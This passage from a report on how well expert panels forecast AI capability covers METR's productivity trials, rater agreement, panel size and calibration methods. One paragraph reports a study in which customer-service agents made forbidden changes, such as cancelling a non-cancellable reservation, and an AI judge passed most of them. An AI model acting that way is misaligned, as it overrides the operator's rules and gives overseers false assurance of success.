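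The small sample casts more doubt on the size of the slowdown than on whether the forecasts were wrong. The interval for the slowdown starts at 2% and widens somewhat after accounting for the choice of developers as well as tasks, so AI may have made almost no difference. Even then, the economists and machine-learning researchers would have been wrong by nearly 40 percentage points.

Many participants also had little practice with the tools. One, who blogs as domenic, had tried AI-assisted programming only in weekend projects before the study. He works for Google, which did not allow him to use most outside AI coding tools in his job. METR replies that developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and that excluding up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI made little difference.

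This reply shows that a few weeks of practice did not help much, but it can't rule out benefits from long experience. At first, only one developer seemed to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor, and AI cut that person's working time by about 25%. A second developer later told METR that he had misreported his experience in the survey and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down, and including him reduces the average saving for experienced users to roughly zero, though two people are far too few to show whether long experience helps.

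A third objection is that the tools soon became outdated. The developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude 4 Opus. METR's researchers told Fortune that the study measured the technology at one moment and that later tools might well help. To find out, METR started a second trial in August 2025.

### The follow-up

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

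Neither result clearly differs from zero. But if the estimate for the ten returning developers is independent of the first trial's, a difference as large as the one between them would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The tools had changed since the first trial, but METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and the developers had become much less willing to work without AI.

One developer in the first trial had already said he probably wouldn't take part again for that reason. By the second trial, such refusals were common enough that METR believes it missed the people who expect the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

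An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. Together, the ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the other nine take 18 hours either way, and the trial shows no benefit.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks the measured savings are likely a lower bound and that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the improvement. The economists' and machine-learning researchers' forecasts may therefore have been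 too high for early 2025 but about right for some developers a year later.

METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, so that participants can't withhold tasks from the study. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models. Those who worked with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This result compares two models, so it does not show how much time either saves over working without AI. The goal was also unusually clear, since anyone can measure how long a program takes to run.

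### Helping a person and finishing a task alone

Experts who forecast benchmark scores often underestimated AI, but those in METR's first trial overestimated how much it would help developers with real work they knew well. Experts may not overestimate AI's practical benefits in general. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team was surprised in 2026 to find that AI was substantially speeding up research at Anthropic.

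Experts could also be right about what agents can do alone but wrong about how much time agents save people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about one hour, yet developers who used it and similar models were slower on tasks of about that length. METR (2025) suggests this is partly because agents are better at work that a program can check.

The time an agent saves depends on how long a person spends instructing and checking it, as well as on its success rate. Suppose a task takes a person *t* minutes. She first gives it to an agent, spends *c* minutes on instructions and checking, and does the task herself if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, her expected time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*t*. She saves time on average only if *c* is less than *p* × *t*.

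In the earlier room-booking example, the office manager needs ten minutes to make the bookings and a temp needs two hours. If an agent gets the bookings right half the time, the temp saves time as long as giving instructions and checking the work take less than an hour. The manager saves time only if she can do both in under five minutes. She may also have to explain the unwritten rules first, which could easily take longer than making the bookings herself.

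AI can also save time without completing a task. One developer in the trial asked Cursor how the project tested a certain kind of change, and it found a helper function that the developer hadn't known about. An agent's success rate would not count that kind of help.

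## What disagreement within a panel shows about reliability

In almost every exercise so far, experts with the same materials gave very different answers. How much this matters depends on why they differed. Organisers can correct a badly worded question, for instance, but they can't remove real uncertainty about the future.

### Five causes of disagreement

Experts may interpret a task differently, in which case their ratings form clusters. The members of each cluster change from task to task because each expert's interpretation depends on the wording. The clusters disappear once someone clarifies the task. In Lorenz and Fritz's study, the simulated experts' estimates all moved close to one figure once the question specified which victims' payments to count.

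Experts who imagine different AI systems form clusters that stay the same across a whole set of tasks, as the numeracy raters did in 2021. The standard deviation of the experts' average ratings was 35 points in that round, compared with 14.5 to 17.3 in the OECD's literacy and science rounds. The numeracy raters were also unusually confident. Only 18% of their questions had a fifth or more uncertain answers, compared with 39% to 54% in the other rounds. Experts who disagree this confidently are probably interpreting the questions differently.

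If experts disagree because their knowledge differs, the gaps between their estimates depend on how close each task is to each expert's field, and they narrow when someone cites a result that the others had missed. Baret and colleagues give the example of language specialists who may underrate AI on questions with pictures because they don't know about recent advances in computer vision. To detect this, the organisers need written reasons, or at least a record of each expert's specialism, as well as the numerical estimates.

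Some experts are more lenient raters than others. A lenient expert gives higher ratings than the rest of the panel by about the same amount on every kind of task, but ranks the tasks much as they do. An expert who is generous about numeracy and average about literacy more likely imagined a narrower system. An expert's overall average is not enough to identify leniency, because it doesn't show how that person ranked the tasks.

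Real uncertainty appears within each expert's own answers, as wide ranges or ratings near the middle of the scale, and it remains after the group has clarified the question and shared its evidence. In LEAP's forecasts, about half of the variation was this kind. The uncertainty can also come from the agent. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 16 analyses of microscope images from published studies and ran every task three times. Scores varied more between repeated runs of one agent than between different agents, so even an expert who knew everything about such an agent could not answer Yes or No.

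To separate these causes, the organisers would have to collect ratings, clarify the wording and collect ratings again, and only then let the experts exchange evidence. In the OECD's meetings, the experts clarified the wording and exchanged evidence at the same time, so even with a second set of ratings, the organisers could not have told which had changed people's minds.

### Measuring agreement

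Cohen's kappa is meant for categories such as Yes and No. For ratings on a numerical scale, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha or the intraclass correlation. In an invented example, Carla and David rate how well AI can do four parts of the room-booking job, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

| Part of the job | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the requests | 4 | 5 |
| Entering the bookings | 3 | 4 |
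| Resolving clashes | 2 | 3 |
| Deciding whom to turn down | 1 | 2 |

Alpha compares two kinds of difference:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average squared difference between ratings of the same task. David is always one point higher, so it is 1. *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the table, whichever task they belong to. The eight ratings form 28 pairs, and their squared differences add up to 96, so *D*ₑ is 96/28, or 3.43. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1/3.43, or 0.71. It would be 1 if Carla and David always agreed, and about 0 if their ratings of the same task were no closer than two ratings picked at random. (Other versions of alpha replace the squared difference with a measure that suits categories or ranks.)

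The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between tasks. Within each task, the variance is 0.5. The averages for the four tasks are 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which have a variance of 1.67. Because each average combines two ratings, differences between raters account for half of 0.5, or 0.25, of that variance. The remaining 1.42 comes from differences between tasks. The intraclass correlation is therefore 1.42/(1.42 + 0.5), or 0.74.

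Carla and David rank the tasks identically, so all of the disagreement in this table comes from a difference in leniency. The version of the intraclass correlation that ignores constant differences between raters would be 1 here. Comparing it with the version that counts those differences shows how much leniency contributes to disagreement.

Both measures also depend on how varied the tasks are. If Carla and David had rated only the two middle tasks, they would still have differed by one point each time, but alpha would have been 0.25 and the intraclass correlation 0.33.

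The intraclass correlation can even be negative. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, asked two experts to rate 21 AI-generated analyses for a lung-cancer study on a 7-point scale. The experts differed by only 0.67 points on average, but the intraclass correlation for overall quality was −0.15. Yao and colleagues explain that this can happen in a small sample when the items differ little compared with the raters' disagreement. The average ratings for the study's two kinds of AI system were 5.1 and 5.5, so the experts must have thought most of the analyses were fairly good. Their ratings support that general verdict but don't show which analyses were better.

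### Stanford's audit of American work tasks

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) compares what workers want from AI agents with what experts think the agents can do. The Stanford University study covers 844 multi-step computer tasks from a US government database of occupations. One task for marketing managers is "Compile lists describing product or service offerings." This description leaves out who will use the lists, where the information is and what makes a list good enough, so two experts can easily picture different work.

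The 52 AI experts were researchers, doctoral students and practitioners who work on language models or agents. At least two of them rated each task on a five-point scale. Alpha was 0.539 for how far current AI could automate the task and 0.511 for how much human involvement it would need. If Shao and colleagues used squared differences, the automation figure means that the average squared difference between two ratings of the same task was 46% of that between two ratings picked at random. Averaging two experts' ratings raises the reliability of the automation scores to about 0.70, by the standard formula 2α/(1 + α). That is useful for comparing large groups of tasks but a weak basis for a conclusion about any one task.

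Even an alpha of 0.539 may be too favourable. Shao and colleagues arranged additional reviews to keep the standard deviation of each task's ratings at or below 1. This can raise alpha considerably, because it removes the largest disagreements from *D*ₒ.

If two experts who know nothing about the tasks choose numbers from 1 to 5 at random, alpha is about 0. Alpha rises if they must choose again whenever the standard deviation of their ratings exceeds 1. If the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the number of ratings, this rule allows a gap of up to two points, and alpha rises to 0.50. The more common formula for samples divides by one less than the number of ratings, so the rule allows a gap of only one point, and alpha rises to 0.82.

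The real experts were surely not guessing, and the additional reviews may have corrected some mistakes. But if alpha was calculated after those reviews, the rule alone could account for a value of about 0.5. Shao and colleagues do not say whether it was.

The workers' ratings show how selecting tasks can raise measured reliability. The 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to do each task for them, and the intraclass correlation was 0.05, so only 5% of the variance came from differences between tasks. Shao and colleagues then kept only the 238 tasks on which workers disagreed less than usual and whose average rating was unusually far from the overall average. They did this to check whether their main results depended on the noisier tasks, and found that they mostly didn't. The intraclass correlation on the selected tasks was 0.405, based on ratings from the same workers.

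Two language models agreed with each other more closely than the Stanford experts did. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, had the models rate all 18,796 task statements in the government database on a four-level scale, from no meaningful role for an agent to full delegation. The models' weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.77. A human rating of 300 of the tasks, made without seeing the models' answers, agreed with the models' consensus at 0.85.

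This doesn't show that language models are better raters than experts. The Stanford audit covered only computer tasks, while the full database also includes physical work, which an agent without a body plainly can't do. A wider range of tasks raises agreement, as it did for Carla and David. The models also had detailed definitions of each level, and they probably learned from much of the same text. Neither study tested an agent on the tasks.

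### Why a larger panel helps less than expected

If experts' errors are independent, they tend to cancel out in the average. But experts read the same papers, see the same demonstrations and work from the same incomplete task description, so when one of them overrates AI on a task, the others are likely to do so too. If each expert's error has a standard deviation σ and any two experts' errors have a correlation ρ, the error of the average of *n* experts has the standard deviation

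σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first stays the same. The table shows the result in percentage points when σ is 25.

| Number of experts | Correlation of 0.4 | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 18 | 11 |
| 12 | 17 | 7 |
| 33 | 16 | 4 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 0 |

If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.4, increasing the panel from five experts to twelve reduces its error by about one point, and adding more experts cannot bring it below 15.8 points. Even a panel of thousands would be only as accurate as two or three independent experts.

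One can estimate the correlation between experts' errors only from questions whose answers are known, not from the panel's ratings alone. In this example, the experts' ratings of a task would have a standard deviation of about 19 points. Anyone who treated twelve such ratings as independent would report a margin of error of about 6 points (19 divided by the square root of 12) for their average, which is typically off by 17.

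Discussion can make a panel agree more while making its average less accurate, which is a reason to worry about the two groups of security specialists who converged on different figures. Suppose discussion reduces each expert's error from 25 points to 20, because the experts share evidence, but raises the correlation between their errors from 0.4 to 0.8, because they adopt one another's arguments. The spread of the twelve ratings then falls from 19 points to 9, but the error of their average rises from 17 points to 18.

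The formula also assumes that the experts' errors average out to zero over many tasks. If the instructions lead every expert to picture a polished demonstration and rate AI 10 points too high on everything, any panel's average will also be 10 points too high, but the ratings will be no more spread out than they would be without that error.

### The OECD's test of panel size

In 2022, the OECD had two groups rate science questions from its test for 15-year-olds. One was a panel of 12 experts from its earlier rounds, and the other was a new group of 33, made up of the 18 experienced computer scientists mentioned earlier and 15 graduate students. The smaller group was on average 78% confident that AI could answer the easy questions, 62% for the medium ones and 56% for the hard ones. The larger group's averages were 73%, 53% and 45%.

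The OECD judged these results similar and decided to continue with small groups, which was sensible given the trouble and cost of recruiting. Baret and colleagues found that money was the most effective incentive (some experts were offered EUR 800). But the larger group was less confident than the smaller one at every level of difficulty, by up to 11 points. If the experts' averages within each group had a standard deviation of about 16 points, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 5 points. An 11-point gap would be about twice that, large enough to suggest that the groups really differed.

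The groups differed in more than size. The twelve had rated AI for the OECD before and saw the questions in advance. The newcomers had done neither, and nearly half of them were students. The newcomers could enter any percentage from 0 to 100. The test therefore can't show what would happen if the OECD added more experts like the first twelve.

Even a perfect match between the two panels would have shown little about their accuracy. With the figures in the table above, the averages of panels of 12 and 33 would typically differ by only 6.5 points, although each would be off by about 16, because the error they share cancels out in the comparison. These panels may also have shared more error than usual, because the OECD's existing experts recommended 13 of the 18 experienced newcomers.

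Comparing the ratings with a real AI system's results is more informative. Researchers gave 16 of the same questions to GPT-3.5, a language model available when the experts made their ratings, and it solved 12. If an average rating above 50% counts as a Yes, the experts were right about 13 of the 16 questions, one more than if they had answered Yes to everything. However, the experts were rating a system that a team could adapt to the test, so GPT-3.5's failures don't strictly prove them wrong.

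### Consistent and wrong

Researchers can easily measure the difference between consistency and accuracy in AI judges, because they can run a judge twice on the same case. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), agents handled 2,160 simulated customer requests to an airline and a shop, and a language model judged each transcript. On a second reading, the judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed only 56.2% of the time with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one.

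In one case, a customer asked an agent to cancel a reservation that the airline's rules did not allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run. Human reviewers confirmed 11 cases in which an agent had made a forbidden change, and the judge passed at least 10 of them. A stronger model passed six. When Im also gave that model the rules, it caught all 11 but failed most of the runs that the agents had handled correctly. A simple program also caught all 11 by checking whether the agent had changed the database when no change was due, but it needed the benchmark's answer key to identify those cases.

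Experts on a panel can agree with each other and still be wrong. If they all rate an agent by how fluently it writes, their ratings will be close, but they will miss errors such as a wrong booking.

### Disagreement about whether the agent succeeded

Checking expert estimates against results assumes that people can tell whether an agent succeeded. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four graduate students reviewed each of 931 runs by phone agents and marked it a success or failure. Pairs of reviewers agreed 88.4% of the time. Just over half of the runs counted as successes, so chance would produce about 50% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.77.

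If the reviewers made mistakes independently, each was wrong about 6% of the time. An agent that really succeeded in 90% of its runs would then get a score of about 85% from a single reviewer, and an expert who had correctly forecast 90% would seem to be 5 points too high. (The students discussed the runs they disagreed on and settled on one answer, which should have removed some of the mistakes.)

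Agreement was similar or better on long tasks that involved several computer applications. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of reviewers agreed on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.88. These reviewers marked each criterion on a list as passed or failed. Such lists help, but someone must still decide what the marks mean for the run as a whole. *iOSWorld* (2026) compares four human reviewers with an AI judge on phone tasks. The reviewers and the judge agreed on 89% of tasks overall, but kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 depending on the reviewer. The reviewer who agreed least with the judge on whole tasks agreed most on the individual criteria. That reviewer and the judge apparently saw much the same facts but differed over what counted as success, though with only 47 tasks this could be chance.

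Reviewers agree more often on whether an agent made an error than on which errors it made. Two people reviewed 185 computer-use runs for *LocalLSTC* (2026). They agreed in 87.6% of runs on whether the agent had made any of the listed control errors, but chose exactly the same set of errors in only 63.2%.

Scoring programs can also be wrong, as some of OSWorld's are. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two reviewers looked for successful computer-use runs that the scoring programs had rejected. One found 37 and the other 35, with 34 in common. In one task, the agent had to name a photo after the mountain in it. The program accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg" but not the agent's "Mount Huashan.jpg". Another task was to add a column to a table that occupied columns A and B. The agent put the new column in D, but the program checked only C. The reviewers' close agreement shows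 that such errors are easy to recognise, but the second case is less clear than the first, because some users would consider an empty column in the middle of a table a mistake.

Human reviewers can also be too generous. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 web-agent runs that another benchmark's reviewers had marked as successful, and rejected eight. In one, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and it chose one with a phone screenshot. If the expert was right, about a quarter of these successes were failures, far more than the 6% error rate calculated above would suggest. That calculation doesn't account for mistakes that reviewers share.

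When there is no answer key, judging how sensibly an agent worked may not show whether its result is correct. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports that automatic verdicts match human ones less well on the process than on the outcome, and attributes this to the process being more subjective. Pan and colleagues had an AI model score each agent's choice of methods and quality checks against a list written by experts, but the scores could not distinguish correct analyses from wrong ones. A reviewer of the room bookings who sees an agent read every email and check every room could likewise approve a calendar that puts the director in the wrong room.

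## How expert estimates can be calibrated

Suppose an organiser wants a panel to estimate how likely an agent is to sort out next week's room bookings. Most of the useful work happens before anyone gives a number, because much of the disagreement on panels comes from people interpreting the question differently.

### Repairing the question

"How well can AI sort out these bookings?" leaves every expert to imagine an agent, a budget and a standard. A repaired version might read:

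> An agent built on a named version of a model gets the inbox, the calendar and the message "Sort out next week's room bookings from the mails in this inbox." It has one attempt, two hours and $5 of computing. It may send the office manager one question, which she will answer. She then inspects the calendar and the sent mails without knowing who or what produced them. What is the probability that she accepts the result without changes?

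Each detail can change the answer a lot. An agent that gets three attempts, or a reply to its question, can succeed far more often than one that gets a single attempt and no reply. The manager should judge the results because people who know the work agree more about them than outsiders do, as METR found with its own software.

The OECD revised its question several times, partly because some experts considered the limit of one year and USD 1 million unrealistic for a commercial project. Baret and colleagues report that for the 2022 science test, the OECD had the experts describe one system for the whole test before giving their ratings, as it did with the numeracy specialists. The experts understood this task better, but they needed a meeting to clear up the remaining misunderstandings. Baret and colleagues add that people will read only a limited amount of background before a long survey,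 so an organiser should include only details that could change an expert's estimate.

Some of the vagueness has to stay, because it is part of the task. The manager may want only a calendar without double bookings, or she may also expect the director to get her usual room. The organiser can ask about each reading separately. If an expert gives the first reading a weight of 0.4 and expects 80% success under it, and gives the second a weight of 0.6 and expects 30%, the total is

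0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%

Another expert might agree with both success rates but give the first reading a weight of 0.8, for a total of 70%. The two experts agree about the AI, but their estimates differ by 20 points because they disagree about what the manager probably meant. She or her colleagues can judge that better than a computer scientist can.

Experts must estimate the success rates for the vague message that the agent will actually receive. An expert who expects 30% under the second reading may assume that the agent won't know about the director's room. If adding a sentence about the room would raise that figure to 75%, it would raise the overall success rate from 50% to 77%. Separate estimates for each reading therefore also show how much a clearer instruction would help.

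### Testing the experts on seed questions

A seed question is one whose answer the organiser knows or will soon know. For the room bookings, the organiser could run the agent on inboxes from past weeks, keep the results secret and ask the experts to predict them.

The usual measure of accuracy for such predictions is the Brier score. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the questions, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In this invented example, two experts predict whether the agent will succeed on each of five inboxes.

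| Inbox | Result | Emma | Her score | Felix | His score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 2 | Success | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 3 | Failure | 30% | 0.09 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 4 | Success | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 5 | Failure | 20% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.08 | | 0.20 |

Felix was closer on all three successes, but his confidence about the third inbox raised his Brier score, where lower is better, by more than all of Emma's errors together raised hers. The Brier score also rewards honesty, because an expert who believes the chance is 70% gets the best expected score by saying 70%.

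Answering 50% every time gives 0.25, but a score below that doesn't prove skill. If the agent fails on nine inboxes out of ten, an expert who always says 10% scores 0.09 without being able to tell one inbox from another. As Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, point out, the scores of two experts are therefore comparable only if both answered the same questions. (The formula they print adds the errors for "happens" and "doesn't happen", which doubles every score, so comparisons between publications also need care.)

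Part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose an expert gives an agent an 80% chance of success on each of ten inboxes, and it succeeds on six. The expert's average score is 0.28. Of this, 0.04 is the squared gap between 80% and 60%, which better calibration would remove. The other 0.24 would remain even if the expert had said 60% each time. The expert could reduce that part only by predicting which inboxes the agent would fail on.

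Ten answers are too few to show that this expert is badly calibrated. An expert whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time in the long run will still see six or fewer successes out of ten about 12% of the time. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

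Seed questions must also resemble the question of interest. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical institution did better than their students on technical questions but not on general knowledge. A quiz about AI news could similarly fail to identify the people who can predict what an AI agent will do with an inbox.

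Seeds that share a cause carry less information than the same number of independent seeds. If the same agent handles all the past inboxes and is unexpectedly good at reading calendars, every expert who didn't know this will be wrong in the same direction on many seeds. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 related seeds were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones. In the paper's model, if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent ones. Seeds about AI are especially likely to be related, because one new AI model can raise scores on many tasks at once.

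### The record of the 2016 survey

Few AI forecasts are old enough to score. In a 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers estimated how many years it would take for each of 32 narrow tasks to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The tasks included folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a bestseller. On one count, ten of the tasks had become feasible by February 2023, while the median forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been 0.26 if the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long.

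The researchers evidently had the overall pace about right, but their score of 0.21 is weaker evidence of whether they knew which tasks would come first. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share that had been achieved, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew that share in 2016, but using 28%, the share the researchers expected, would have scored 0.22. Their ranking did contain some information, since randomly reassigning their forecasts among the tasks would have scored about 0.27 on average.

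The score also depends on some rough choices. The scorer rounded 20 forecasts between 10% and 50% down to 10%, and AI had done six of those 20 tasks. The survey asked what a leading laboratory could do within a year if it tried, but the scorer counted only what someone had publicly done. For example, the video game Angry Birds counted as a failure, though perhaps no leading laboratory had seriously attempted it. When the scorer changed two verdicts after readers objected, the score went from 0.19 to 0.21.

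The record may not have lasted, either. One reader pointed out that researchers in a 2022 repeat of the survey predicted that several tasks were about five years away, but ChatGPT could do them within months. Few of the 32 tasks resemble a vague office request, so even an excellent forecasting score would be weak evidence about the room bookings.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical method

Once the organiser has a clear question and perhaps some seed results, they have to combine the experts' answers into one estimate. Three well-known procedures for doing this differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other and whether an expert's past accuracy affects their influence on the estimate.

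| | Delphi method | IDEA protocol | Cooke's classical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | Private | Private, after looking up evidence | Private |
| Contact between experts | Written feedback from the organiser | A discussion led by a facilitator | None needed |
| Second estimates | Yes, sometimes several rounds | Yes, private | No |
| Seed questions | No | Optional | Required |
| Usual weights | Equal | Equal or by performance | By performance |

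IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) resembles the modified Delphi method that the OECD used, but it requires a private second estimate, which the OECD's experts never gave. The discussion isn't meant to produce consensus. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol, explains that participants tried to reach a shared understanding of terms, and that their scores stayed anonymous to limit peer pressure.

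Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on forecasts for Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a harmful starfish and the number of days with warm water. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups. Participants gave a best estimate and a range for each quantity, discussed the results remotely with their group and could then revise their estimates. Of the 44 who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The largest gains usually came from people who had misread a question. Two people's starfish estimates moved closer to the truth by more than 20 starfish per survey tow, on a scale where 0.22 per tow is enough to signal a possible outbreak.

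The groups' averages improved less, because usually only one or two members changed their answer to a given question. About half of these changes moved the average in the right direction. The groups' ranges improved more clearly. They should have contained the truth 80% of the time, and did so for 69% of questions before the discussion and 77% after it.

Choosing the best estimators in advance didn't work. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and colleagues had not recommended the most accurate participants. Groups of five to nine did as well as the full group of 58 who finished. For the room bookings, an organiser could reasonably invite two AI researchers, two people who use agents daily, a forecaster and two experienced office workers, without searching for a leading authority.

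### Weighting experts by performance

Cooke's classical method, named after the risk analyst Roger Cooke, relies on seed questions about quantities. An expert might have to estimate how many of 40 room requests an agent placed correctly. For each quantity the expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. As Calleo sets it out, the method compares these shares, *pₖ*, with the shares that actually occurred, *sₖ*, over *N* questions:

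*T* = 2*N* · Σ *sₖ* ln(*sₖ* / *pₖ*)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance, assuming independent questions. An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are. Experts who score below a cut-off on calibration get no weight, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined estimate does best on the seed questions.

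An expert's weight falls steeply with each error. If an expert answers 20 seed questions and the true values fall into the four bins 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, the calibration score is 1. With counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3, which show some overconfidence, the score is 0.10, and with 4, 6, 6 and 4 it is 0.006. Two more true values in the outer bins thus cut the expert's weight by a factor of about 17. But if the 20 questions were related and gave only as much information as 12 independent ones, Calleo's simplest correction would raise the last score tenfold, to 0.06. In his simulations, the uncorrected method rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%.

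Cooke and his colleagues have a good argument for testing experts. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Averaging everyone equally therefore gives most of the weight to people who fail the test. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, weighting experts by their test performance did better than equal weighting in 32 of those studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that the medians of performance-weighted combinations improved predictions by 58%, compared with 29% for equally weighted ones.

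The result of 32 out of 33 comes from the same seed questions that determined the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* criticizes an earlier comparison of 45 studies for the same problem, which also judged the results with the formula that had set the weights. If twelve equally skilled experts each get 70% of questions right on average, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them gets nine or more right out of ten. A method that gives this person most of the weight will score very well on those ten questions, but the weighting won't improve its results on the next ten.

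A fair test would score the combined estimate on the questions the panel was convened to answer. The answers to those questions rarely become known, so researchers instead use some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Hanea and colleagues say that performance weights also do better in these tests. They add that all of this evidence concerns quantities, and that reliably measuring accuracy on probabilities of single events takes far more seed questions.

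Results from other fields are mixed. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) found that weighting human forecasts of U.S. COVID-19 deaths by performance made the combined forecast better or worse, depending on how the analysts filled in missing forecasts. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), on surveys of inflation forecasts, describes equal weights as hard to beat in practice.

Weighting by performance also has practical drawbacks. The OECD's account of its method warns that testing experts can alienate them, though Bolger and Rowe, who doubt the value of such weighting, helped to write that account. Anyone who helps to write the seed questions can't be on the panel. In *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of an oyster parasite, two international specialists helped to write 15 seed questions and so could not take part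 in the workshop. In an office, a manager who helped to write the questions would be excluded for the same reason.

For the room bookings, it is better to weight the experts' estimates equally unless the organiser has results from many varied inboxes. A dozen past runs are too few to rank the experts reliably, though they may be enough to show that the whole panel is too optimistic.

### Choosing an average

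Equal weights still leave a choice between averages. Suppose five experts give the agent a 2%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60% chance of success. The mean is 24% and the median is 20%. A third option is to convert each probability into log-odds, also called the logit:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The five values are −3.89, −2.20, −1.39, −0.85 and 0.41. Their average is −1.58, which converts back to 17%.

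The log-odds average is lower because it gives more weight to very small and very large probabilities. If the first expert had said 0.1% instead of 2%, the log-odds average would have fallen to 10%, while the mean would still have rounded to 24% and the median would not have changed. An answer of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds, so the analyst must replace it with a small positive number, and that choice can determine the result.

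The right way to average estimates depends on why the experts differ. Averaging log-odds gives the 2% estimate a lot of influence, which is justified if it comes from someone who has watched this agent fail on similar inboxes. If the expert mistakenly assumed that the agent could not open the calendar, the estimate should be excluded. When the experts have different but plausible readings of the request in mind, their estimates should be combined in a mean weighted by how likely each reading is, as in the 50% calculated earlier.

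The choice of method for combining estimates often matters less than one might expect. Hanea and colleagues compared 21 methods, using forecasts of world events and of whether psychology experiments would replicate. Within each of their three datasets, the methods' average Brier scores differed by at most 0.04. The plain mean and the median were among the weaker methods, and the best usually took the mean and moved it further from 50%. This adjustment is made because, when several cautious people have different evidence, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than their average forecast expresses.

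An organiser should be wary of copying this for AI. Pushing an estimate away from 50% helps only when the estimate is already on the correct side, as the mean was for at least 84% of the questions in those datasets. Hanea and colleagues had also tuned the strength of the push to the known answers. At the strength they used for the psychology experiments, the room-booking panel's 24% would become about 2%. The panel's five answers don't justify that much confidence that the agent will fail.

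### Correcting the panel's past errors

If a panel has a record, the organiser can correct its next estimate for the mistakes it usually makes. A simple way is to fit this line to past forecasts and outcomes:

logit(*p*′) = *a* + *b* · logit(*p*)

Here *p* is the panel's probability and *p*′ is the corrected one. Ordinary logistic regression fits the line by finding the *a* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. A negative *a* means the panel has been too optimistic in general, and a *b* below 1 means its forecasts have been too extreme.

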